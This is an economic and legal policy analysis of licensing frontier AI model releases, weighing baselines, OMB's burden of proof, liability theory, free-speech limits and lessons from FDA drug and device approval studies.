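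The administration denies that it approves models. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. But OpenAI had said it received a green light, according to Fortune (2026).

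For Fable and Mythos, the June 12 letter was a license requirement in form and in effect, because Anthropic could not legally offer them to foreigners until Commerce acted. No such requirement applied to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could legally have released it to everyone on June 26. But doing so would have risked a letter like the one Anthropic received, and in practice the default depended on what OpenAI thought officials would do. The Center for American Progress is right about Fable and Mythos and has a reasonable case about GPT-5.6, but two cases in one month don't show that every new model needs approval.

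The courts may also limit what Commerce can do. One rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals, which a post on the Harvard Law Review blog described as odd. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's published opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but thinks Congress should create a proper process if the government wants to switch models on and off. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive set aside.

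### Three baselines

The table compares three baselines, assuming that the agency meets its 90-day target and that developers don't hold the models back themselves.

| Baseline | Wait for public release without a license | Delay that a 90-day license adds | Main effect of the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written law only | None | 90 days | Adds delay |
| Current practice | 13 to 43 days, not known in advance | 47 to 77 days | Adds delay, but may replace an unpredictable wait with a known clock |
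| Current practice plus a likely statute | 21 to 34 days, mostly fixed by law | 56 to 69 days | Adds delay, but little safety or predictability |

The low figure for current practice is the delay to GPT-5.6. The high figure adds the full 30 days of government access, assuming the developer could not have used any of that time for its own preparations. The figures for the likely statute start from the 21 days of access in the testing-and-stop option and add another 13-day hold. All these estimates of the wait are rough, because some customers can use a model during a limited preview and two episodes are too few to show what a typical year would look like.

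Under the written-law baseline, the analyst accepts the White House's statement that federal review is voluntary. The license then adds the most delay and gets the most credit for safety. But the export-control statute is also written law. If the courts uphold the June 12 letter, Commerce can impose a license on a model overnight, and the analyst has to forecast how often it will do so. That forecast would make this baseline the same as the current-practice baseline. If the courts reject the letter, the written-law baseline becomes much more realistic.

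Under the current-practice baseline, officials sometimes ask for a delay, and a developer that refuses may receive a letter. Anthropic lost its two models within hours, and its customers had no time to prepare. A license could give developers a known date, so they could schedule computing capacity and their customers could plan the switch to a new model.

But a license would bring this benefit only if the agency kept to its schedule, which nothing compels it to do, and other officials stopped intervening. An agency can't repeal Commerce's export-control powers by rule. A developer might wait 90 days for its license and still get a letter from Commerce like the one Anthropic received three days after release. Congress could prevent this by giving one agency sole power to stop a model. Anthropic's draft bill is similar in that it would bar every department except Commerce from acting to suspend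 a model. Even then, many developers would probably prefer an uncertain wait of two weeks to a certain wait of three months.

Counting current practice in the baseline also reduces the safety benefit of licensing, though perhaps by less than it seems. The June interventions and the order's classified tests both concern hacking. If a license also covered biological weapons and loss of control, analysts could still credit it with preventing most of those harms.

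The third baseline adds a statute passed by the Congress that convenes in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. Democrats still lack the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump's order disclaims licensing, so a bill he would sign is more likely to require testing and allow emergency halts than to require a license.

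Such a statute would look much like the testing-and-stop option. With the statute as the baseline, that option would have almost no costs or benefits, and the total effect of a license would be close to its incremental effect. A license would add safety only by stopping dangerous models that the statute gave officials no power to halt. Because the statute would already set a time limit, a license could do little to make waits more predictable.

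Using only this baseline would be a mistake, because Congress may pass nothing, or it may pass a licensing law instead of a milder one. If it passes a licensing law, the agency's rule would largely repeat the statute, and measured against that law the rule would seem to cost almost nothing. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should use a pre-statute baseline when much of a rule restates requirements that would apply without the rule. The analysis would then show the costs and benefits of licensing itself.

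Current practice is probably the best baseline for the main estimate, because officials have shown that they will intervene. Estimates using the other two baselines should appear beside it. Moving from written law to the high end of current practice lowers the license's estimated cost by about $8.5 billion a year in the running example, because 43 days of delay per model are no longer attributed to the license. The analyst would also have to reduce the license's estimated safety benefit, since the interventions that cause this delay might also stop some dangerous models.

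## Meeting the burden of proof for a control on entry

Whichever baseline the analyst uses, a license has to meet a burden of proof that OMB applies to few other rules. Under the heading "The Presumption Against Economic Regulation", OMB's 2003 circular sets "a particularly demanding burden of proof" for four kinds of rule: price controls in competitive markets, production or sales quotas in such markets, uniform quality standards where voluntary standards or a warning to buyers would be enough, and controls on entry into employment or production.

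OMB makes two exceptions for entry controls. One covers the management of common property, such as fisheries and airwaves. The other, which matters for AI, covers controls "where indispensable to protect health and safety". OMB's example is the Federal Aviation Administration's tests for commercial pilots.

Under a deployment license, a new firm could sell nothing until officials approved its first model. An agency would therefore have a weak argument that the license controls products and not entry, even though a developer could go on selling its older models. If OIRA accepted that argument anyway, the license would still resemble a uniform quality standard, and the agency would have to show that voluntary standards and disclosure were not enough.

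If the agency shows that a license is indispensable, the license only has to pass the usual comparison of benefits and costs. Otherwise the agency may still propose it but needs stronger evidence than usual, and OMB doesn't say how much stronger. One sensible test is whether the license would still pass if it worked half as well as expected. In the running example, a 90-day delay for each of the 12 models costs about $17.8 billion a year. If the license removes 20% of the expected $100 billion loss, its benefits exceed its costs by about $2 billion, but if it removes only 10%, its benefits fall short by nearly $8 billion.

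### How the wording changed in 2023

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) replaced the burden of proof with a warning that it is "particularly difficult to demonstrate positive net benefits" for these kinds of rule. It also limited the item on entry controls to "well-functioning competitive markets" and dropped the exception for health and safety. An agency licensing AI would hardly have needed that exception, because it could have argued that a market doesn't function well when a seller can do more damage than it could ever pay for. The 2003 text is now back in force, so the agency has to show that the license is indispensable, which is harder.

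Ganesh Sitaraman and Shelley Welton, law professors who study regulated industries, had criticized the draft of the 2023 version in *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (The Regulatory Review, 2023). The draft still had the exceptions for health, safety and common property. They objected that OMB offered no evidence for its general claim, and that whether it holds depends on the problem and the market. They also found the exceptions too narrow, since textbooks give other reasons to restrict entry, such as preventing destructive competition or stopping new firms from taking only the most profitable customers. They wanted OMB to remain neutral between regulatory tools.

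OMB told commenters that it had revised a passage on performance standards, which the two had also criticized. In *OMB's Problematic Circular A-4 Rewrite*, Crews (2023) complained that the draft had dropped the explicit presumption and asked OMB to restore it. He argued that new technology keeps weakening the argument that markets fail.

Sitaraman and Welton are right that a general presumption is no substitute for evidence about a particular market. But their objection would add little to the case for a frontier AI license, because the license's main justification is safety, which the 2003 exception already covers. Destructive competition might add something to that case if developers cut back on testing to release first, but the agency would need evidence that they do.

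### Regulation before harm and liability after it

To show that a license is indispensable, an agency must explain why milder measures would fail. One of them is to let victims sue after an accident. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, compared lawsuits with safety rules. In his model, firms differ in how much harm they could do, and the regulator knows less about this than they do. Victims don't always sue, and a firm can't pay out more than it owns. Let *x* be a firm's spending on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm, *q* the probability of a lawsuit and *w* the firm's wealth. Then:

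cost to society = *x* + *p(x)* × *h*

cost to the firm under liability = *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *w*)

A firm spends too little on precautions if it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay the damages in full. Suppose one developer, worth $1 trillion, accounts for the whole 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and could halve this chance for $20 billion a year. The precaution would save society $50 billion a year on average. But the developer could pay at most $1 trillion in damages. Even if a lawsuit were certain, the precaution would save it only $5 billion a year on average, so it would not spend the $20 billion.

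Regulation, by contrast, fails because a regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard, which will be too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that society generally does best with both. The standard should then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit still gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it.

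*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. For frontier AI, two of them favor liability. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and liability costs less to administer because courts act only after harm, while a licensing office has to review every model. The other two favor regulation, because a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and victims may never learn which model helped an attacker. Shavell thought the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

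Shavell's model supports acting before harm, but it doesn't favor a license over the testing-and-stop option. Regulation in that model means a required level of care, and a rule that made developers test their models and protect the weights would qualify. An agency can't cite it as proof that a developer should also need permission.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, studied negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. They found that firms can take too little care when they are unsure how much a court will demand, and that a safety standard can then correct the problem. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than it would be if regulation were used alone. Frontier AI developers probably face this uncertainty, because courts have hardly begun to decide what counts as reasonable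 care in developing a frontier model. But this result also concerns a minimum standard, not a license.

*Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), compares liability, withdrawal and approval in advance as ways to regulate a new activity. In its model, nobody knows at first whether the activity is good or bad. Costly experiments before launch give some information, experience after launch gives more, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. Liability should not apply to activities with large benefits for other people, because it would discourage them, but it is useful when those benefits are small. Where approval is the right tool, the regulator should be lenient.

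The theoretical model assumes that withdrawal is possible. This is true of AI systems on the developer's own servers, so a licensing office following this advice would approve them fairly readily and monitor them after release. Leniency is much harder to defend for published weights because they can't be withdrawn.

### What "indispensable" would require

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a condition close to OMB's, writing that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where the evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. The argument for a frontier AI license needs five premises. The table shows whether they hold for a model with published weights, a hosted model (one that users reach only through the developer's servers) and a model that causes harm before release.

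| Premise | Published weights | Hosted model | Harm before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is severe | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| It falls on outsiders | Yes | Mostly, though customers may suffer too | Only if it spreads beyond the laboratory |
| It is irreversible | Yes, and so is the release | Deaths are, but the developer can end access | Theft of the weights is, but a contained accident may not be |
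| The developer could not pay | For the largest losses | For the largest losses | For the largest losses |
| A stop order after release would come too late | Yes | If the harm is fast or hidden | Yes, but so would a deployment license |

To show severity, the agency should rest its case on deaths and injuries. A cyberattack that only cost people money could count as a catastrophe under the terms of the two options, but it might fall outside OMB's exception, which protects health and safety. The agency will have to rely mostly on forecasts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a different matter.

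**Harm to outsiders.** If a model put only its buyers at risk, the agency could require a warning and let them decide. But a warning doesn't protect someone who dies in an epidemic that a stranger started with a model's advice. Harm that starts in a laboratory can also reach outsiders, as it did in the Hugging Face breach. This premise would not be met if an agent deleted only its developer's own files.

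**Irreversibility.** A developer can prevent further harm from a hosted model but not from one whose weights it has published, though a death is permanent in either case. A thief who steals a hosted model's weights can also keep using them, so this premise partly depends on the developer's security.

One argument for licensing is that developers couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Many developers covered by the license could pay for a $1 billion accident, so this argument applies only to much larger losses. Even then, the agency has to consider compulsory insurance, because OMB lists required bonds and insurance among the alternatives worth exploring. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a broader system modeled on nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable for AI catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, but only up to a cap, which would help make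 the risk insurable. To the objection that a cap encourages carelessness, the paper replies that a firm's solvency already limits what it can pay.

Such a system could cover a loss of several billion dollars without making anyone wait for a license. A $10 trillion loss is far more than private insurers could plausibly cover, so the premise holds for the catastrophe in the running example.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval regulation for frontier AI, argues that AI's possible harms are so hard to predict that liability would probably not make developers take full account of them. That is plausible, but the same unpredictability weakens the argument for a license, since officials can't easily test for a danger nobody has foreseen.

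*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that lawsuits can't prevent every harm because they come afterward, and calls for regulation alongside them. A stop order comes earlier than a lawsuit and can work within hours on a hosted model, as the Commerce Department's letter on Fable and Mythos did, but noticing the danger takes longer. Officials could still interrupt a hacking campaign that needed the model for several weeks. But if a terrorist obtained a usable weapon design in one afternoon, switching off the model the next day would be too late.

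Under the testing-and-stop option, officials also don't have to wait for a model's release, because they have 21 days of access beforehand. A license is therefore necessary only for models that officials suspect are dangerous but can't prove are dangerous in that time. This also applies to models with published weights. The number of such models depends on how well tests detect danger.

Among licenses, only one required for training could help prevent harm before a model's release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that such a license could require security measures, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. An ordinary safety rule, enforced with inspections and fines, could require the same things. The advantage of a training license is that officials could check security before there was anything to steal. To show that the license is necessary, the agency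 would have to demonstrate that inspections during the training run would miss too much.

The argument for licensing is strongest for published weights and weaker for hosted models, where the agency would have to identify harms that happen too fast for a stop order to prevent. An agency that requires a license for every release should justify the requirement separately for published weights and hosted models, or it may meet the burden of proof for only part of its rule.

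Even for published weights, a license has to be able to prevent the harm. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models and that Americans will be able to download those with open weights. If a foreign model with the same dangerous abilities is already available, blocking an American one prevents little harm. The agency would have to show that American models are far enough ahead of foreign ones for refusing a license to prevent harm, and how long that lead would last.

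### Statutory authority and free speech

However good its evidence, an agency can require a license only if Congress has authorized it to. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization for powers of vast economic and political significance, and requiring permission to release frontier models would probably count as one. The Commerce Department has used its export-control powers in a similar way, but it is disputed whether they extend that far. A general license would almost certainly need a new statute.

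That statute would then face a challenge under the First Amendment. Critics regard required approval of models as a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before publication. Castro compares AI models to software, publishing and speech, and points out that American law usually punishes fraud or defamation after publication rather than requiring approval beforehand. He also fears political misuse, arguing that Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

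The usual reply is that a safety review concerns what a model can do, not which opinions it expresses. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) offers some support for this. In that case, a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. The same reasoning fits a model that breaks into computers. It fits less well when the danger is that a model explains how to make a pathogen, because reviewers must then judge the content of its answers, even if they ignore its opinions.

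This distinction could decide whether a license may block a model by default until the agency approves it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor must, within a short, fixed time, either approve the film or go to court, where he bears the burden of proof. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require those safeguards for park permits issued without regard to what people would say. If judges treated AI review like film censorship, an agency could not block a model by staying silent, and the license would be close to the testing-and-stop option. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for refusal to specific dangerous abilities and forbidding officials to consider a model's political views.

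## What reviews of drug approval found

No agency has run a general licensing program for frontier AI, so evidence on how well licensing works has to come from other fields. Drug approval offers the most. Economists and doctors have tried for more than fifty years to measure how many good drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps from patients and how many harmful ones it approves.

### How the FDA became a licensing office

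A company that has tested a new drug on animals must send the FDA a plan before it tests the drug on people. Human trials usually run in three phases. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned patients. The company then applies for approval, and nobody may sell the drug until the FDA grants it. Afterward the agency can demand stronger warnings or press the company to withdraw the drug.

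Until 1962, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling. This was a notification requirement with a power to object, so it had the same default as the testing-and-stop option.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 on drugs he considered expensive and of doubtful value. Congress might never have acted on them without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had held up the drug's application under the old law, so it never went on sale in the United States, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. They also removed the time limit on FDA review and gave the agency control over human trials.

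The 1962 law is therefore a rare case of a country replacing a regulator's power to object with a full licensing requirement. But Congress also raised the standard of proof at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to what followed.

Thalidomide is also weaker evidence for licensing than it seems. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm emerged and might well have approved it eventually. The delay protected Americans because Europeans took the drug first, which revealed the harm. Delaying an AI license would offer similar protection only if a comparable model were already in use elsewhere, and the most advanced American models may have no such counterpart.

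### Fewer new drugs after 1962

In the best-known study of the amendments, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman reported that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single active formula that nobody has sold before. Other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing ones, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

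To find out how much of this fall the law had caused, Peltzman had to estimate what companies would have done without it. He assumed that they want a certain number of formulas on the market, depending on how much medicine they expect to sell, and that each year they close part of the gap between that number and the formulas they already have. He then fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

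new entities in a year = −2,990 + 471 × *X* + 46 × *P* − 0.67 × *N*

*X* is the logarithm of prescriptions sold about two years earlier, *P* is the logarithm of spending on doctors at the same time, and *N* is the number of entities that companies had already introduced since 1945. The equation accounted for 80% of the variation between years. When Peltzman put in the figures for the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new entities a year, 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

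He then used demand for the drugs that reached the market to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and subtracted the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. The losses were much larger than the savings. The net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases, and the conclusion held when he judged the drugs by medical experts' opinions instead of market demand.

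The counterfactual is the weak part of the study. It rests on 15 yearly observations and has no measure of how hard it was to find new drugs. Postwar chemists had made rapid progress with antibiotics and psychiatric drugs, and if the easy discoveries were running out, the equation would wrongly attribute the resulting drop in new drugs to the law. Peltzman also left out the ratio of researchers' wages to production workers' wages because he lacked continuous data, though the figures he had showed no increase after 1962.

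The timing raises another doubt, because the number of new entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation attributes that fall to changes in the market and predicts a recovery, which never came. If no recovery was expected, the loss would be the drop from 27 drugs a year to the 16 a year after 1962, or 11 a year instead of 25.

Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of what Congress did. Peltzman's comparison with Britain helps account for this, because the drug had directly harmed British families too. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new entities as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced only 0.52 times as many. The American flow therefore fell by 54% relative to Britain's, while the equation implies a fall of 66% for the same later years. The comparison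 could understate the effect of the American law, because British officials had also begun reviewing drugs and British companies may have abandoned drugs that they could not profitably bring to America. The comparison is strong evidence of a large effect, though the exact size remains uncertain.

An analyst should be more careful with Peltzman's figure for net costs, which he expressed as a tax of 5% to 10%. He counted the benefit of avoiding useless drugs but left safety to a longer study. An AI license would exist almost entirely for safety, so his figure is of little help in judging whether it would be worthwhile. His evidence on the number of new products is more useful, because it shows that the cost of a license includes products that nobody develops and the agency therefore never sees.

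Later work has applied Peltzman's approach to cases where the FDA eased approval. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the 2017 renewal of the fee program for generic drugs, after which more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper generics reduced the reward for inventing new drugs, but the gain to consumers was larger. The paper also found that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Each month of delay does unusual harm in a pandemic, so this result shows how much the harm from a licensing requirement depends on which products are waiting for approval.

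### What faster review gained and lost

By 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay application fees and the FDA agreed to performance goals, including deadlines for its decisions. The average fell to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Review times can exceed the deadlines because the FDA may decide to request more data, after which the company applies again.

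Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate whether faster reviews under the fee program were worth the risks. They found that the faster reviews had raised companies' profits by $7 billion to $11 billion and benefited consumers by $7 billion to $20 billion. They converted the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared this gain with a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the fee program and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

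The life-years lost were estimated from deaths and their effect on life expectancy, while the life-years gained are a dollar amount, including company profits, divided by $100,000 per life-year. At $300,000 per life-year, another value that economists use, the gain falls to between 47,000 and 103,000 life-years, and the low end is smaller than the upper bound on the loss. Philipson and Sun (2007) made the comparison in dollars in an earlier paper, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* They put the gain from faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost in reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

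A more serious problem is how the researchers counted deaths. They relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has done harm, and most harm goes unreported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the reports led to an estimate of 1,349 deaths. The epidemiologist David Graham and colleagues instead compared patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in California who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. Their results implied 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal, or about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At the 16 years of life per death that Philipson's team used, the loss is between 620,000 and a million life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of the gain from all the faster reviews.

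An FDA official dismissed Graham's figures because they came from a mathematical model with many assumptions. Even if the figures are right, the harm counts against the fee program only if the FDA would otherwise have refused Vioxx or discovered the danger before it went on sale. With a slower review, the FDA might have approved it a year later, and the heart attacks would have started a year later too. Nobody knows which would have happened, so the study does not settle whether faster review saved lives on balance.

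The dispute over Vioxx shows that an approval agency's average record can mislead. A single widely used drug could cancel the benefits of speeding up hundreds of reviews. Harm would be even more unevenly distributed across AI licenses, so several years without a disaster would be weak evidence that reviewers were making good decisions.

### Whether deadlines lowered quality

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied whether deadlines led the FDA to approve less safe drugs. Under the fee agreements, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of those approved at other times.

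The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five severe warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

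The corrected rates amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but with numbers this small, a dispute over a few warnings could change that conclusion. If three of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to about six, and chance could plausibly explain it.

The deadlines may not be the cause of the later safety problems. Reviewers finish easy applications early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline may be the ones with more worrying side effects. Those drugs could have more problems later even with unlimited review time. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied a larger set of outcomes. They found that decisions pile up before deadlines and again linked last-minute approvals with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and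 Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the answer as well as the best knowledge of its own records.

Deadlines clearly changed when FDA reviewers made their decisions, causing the decisions to bunch together. It is plausible but unproven that the deadlines also led reviewers to approve more dangerous drugs.

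Two FDA changes announced in 2025 offer new tests of both questions. In March, the Department of Health and Human Services said it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency, but that drug reviewers would keep theirs. In June, the FDA announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one or two months of a final application. Researchers can soon measure the effect on review times, but judging safety will take longer. Merck, for example, sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it.

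### American and European medical devices

Most studies of the FDA compare it with a hypothetical FDA that behaved differently. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared it with a real alternative, Europe's system for approving medical devices. They used data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. In Europe, private organizations certified that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomized trial.

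| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Availability of stents sold in both places | 10 months later | First |
| Stents with a published clinical trial | 85% | 20% of those sold only in Europe |
| Average patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 for those sold only in Europe |

Americans never received 81% of the stent models on the European market. Those models made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used, so counting missing products exaggerates the loss.

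To judge whether the extra testing was worth the delay, Grennan and Town looked at how European doctors used stents that were undergoing American trials. Use of these stents increased and became steadier over time, as it would if doctors were learning from the results. Use of stents that were not in American trials showed neither pattern, even though uncertainty about the two groups had been similar at the start. Doctors evidently learned very little from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stents led to which outcomes.

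The researchers then built a model of the stent market to compare different amounts of testing. Total benefits to patients and companies were greatest when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europe could have gained 3% to 7% by requiring more testing, and its welfare would have fallen by 6.4% without the American trials, which it benefited from but did not require.

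This is the most favorable evidence for strict approval in these studies, but it concerns proof that a device works. Both systems checked safety, so comparing them cannot show the value of a safety review, which is the main thing an AI license would provide. The study also covers only one product, and its users, heart specialists, follow the research closely.

Its findings on testing after release may be more useful to an AI regulator. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, total benefits would rise by 15% to 18%, because regulators could allow stents onto the market sooner without leaving doctors uninformed. This is an upper bound because the assumption is extreme, but it suggests that an agency should compare a longer review with better monitoring after release, which both AI options allow.

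### How many false approvals to accept

People have long accused the FDA of both approving and rejecting drugs too readily. According to an essay on the Cato Institute's website, there is no obvious way to decide who is right, and attempts to find out have been poorly received. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) proposed a method and used it to calculate how strong the evidence for a drug should be, given how bad the disease is. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out the details in a working paper with the same title.

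In a drug trial, a false approval means approving a drug that doesn't work, and a false refusal means rejecting one that does. Researchers usually design trials so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and a useful one has a chance of about 80% or more. These numbers are conventions from manufacturing, and they are the same whether the disease is mild or fatal.

The alternative starts by putting a cost on each error. Let *c₁* be the harm per patient from the side effects of a useless drug, and *c₂* the harm per patient from going without a useful one. The method estimates *c₂* from national health statistics:

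*c₂* = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The statistics weight each year of disability by its severity, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Applying the same formula to harm from medical treatment in general gives a *c₁* of 0.07.

The trial itself also has costs. If the drug is useless, the *n* patients who receive it suffer its side effects for nothing. If it works, each extra patient lengthens the trial and delays treatment for everyone. Let *N* be the number of people with the disease, *a* the chance of a false approval and *b* the chance of a false refusal. If the drug is as likely to work as not, then:

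expected cost = ½ × *c₁* × (*N* × *a* + *n*) + ½ × *c₂* × *N* × (*b* + 0.00004 × *n*)

The last term means that the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group counts as 4% as bad as rejecting a useful drug. The calculation then finds the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total. A lower pass mark raises *a* and reduces *b*, while a bigger trial can reduce both but takes longer.

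| Disease | Severity (*c₂*) | Best chance of a false approval | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These figures are from the working paper, and the published article gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer. Either way, the conventional 2.5% is far too strict for a disease that kills most patients quickly and slightly too lax for one that most patients survive.

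A small example shows why. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease, and a trial with about 1,000 patients in each group tests a drug that has an even chance of working. Under the strict rule, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing and a useful one has a 20% chance of failing. Under a lenient rule, the chances are 28% and 1.3%. Approving a useless drug costs the equivalent of 7,000 deaths (100,000 × 0.07). If the severity of the disease is 0.7, rejecting a useful drug costs the equivalent of 70,000. Leaving out the costs of the trial itself, the expected losses are:

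strict rule: ½ × 2.5% × 7,000 + ½ × 20% × 70,000 = about 7,090

lenient rule: ½ × 28% × 7,000 + ½ × 1.3% × 70,000 = about 1,440

The lenient rule avoids four-fifths of the loss. But if the disease is mild, with a severity of 0.007, rejecting a useful drug causes a loss of only 700. The loss is then about 160 under the strict rule and about 985 under the lenient one, so the strict rule does better.

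The method's main strength is that it makes an agency's values explicit, but its results depend on strong simplifying assumptions: every useless drug has the same side effects, a drug either works to a fixed degree or not at all, and an ineffective drug does no harm by drawing patients away from a better one. The method also leaves out how companies would respond. If nearly three useless drugs in ten could pass, companies might submit many more of them, and the even odds would no longer hold.

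Officials have been slow to give up the conventional threshold. Draft FDA guidance discusses judging drugs mainly by Bayesian methods, which can combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. But one approach it describes sets the threshold for approval to maintain the usual rate of false approvals.

### What carries over to AI

An AI licensing office would make the same two kinds of error as the FDA, but it could measure some of their effects from the start. It could publish how long each application took from first filing to decision, which licensed models it later suspended, and whether models similar to those it refused went on to cause harm abroad. The studies of the FDA had data on review times and withdrawals but no reliable count of the harm approved drugs did. Congress could avoid some of the same disputes about AI by also requiring developers to report harm from licensed models.

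The American experience with fees also suggests that more funding can shorten the wait for approval. The FDA planned to spend about $680 million on reviews of new drugs in 2008, about half of it from companies. In the running example, each day of delay for all 12 models costs residents about $197 million, so a budget of that size would pay for itself if it shortened the average wait by four days. Fees would make such a budget easier to raise, though an agency that depends on applicants for its income may become reluctant to turn them down. Congress could reduce that risk by charging the fee whether or not the agency grants a license.

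Deadlines are riskier. If the AI agency had to decide within 60 days instead of 90, residents would gain about $5.9 billion a year from earlier releases. But this gain would disappear if hurried reviews raised the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points. Carpenter's results are too uncertain to predict such an increase, and one that small would be very hard to detect. An agency with a firm deadline should at least be able to extend it for a model with worrying test results, and should record how close to the deadline it made each decision.

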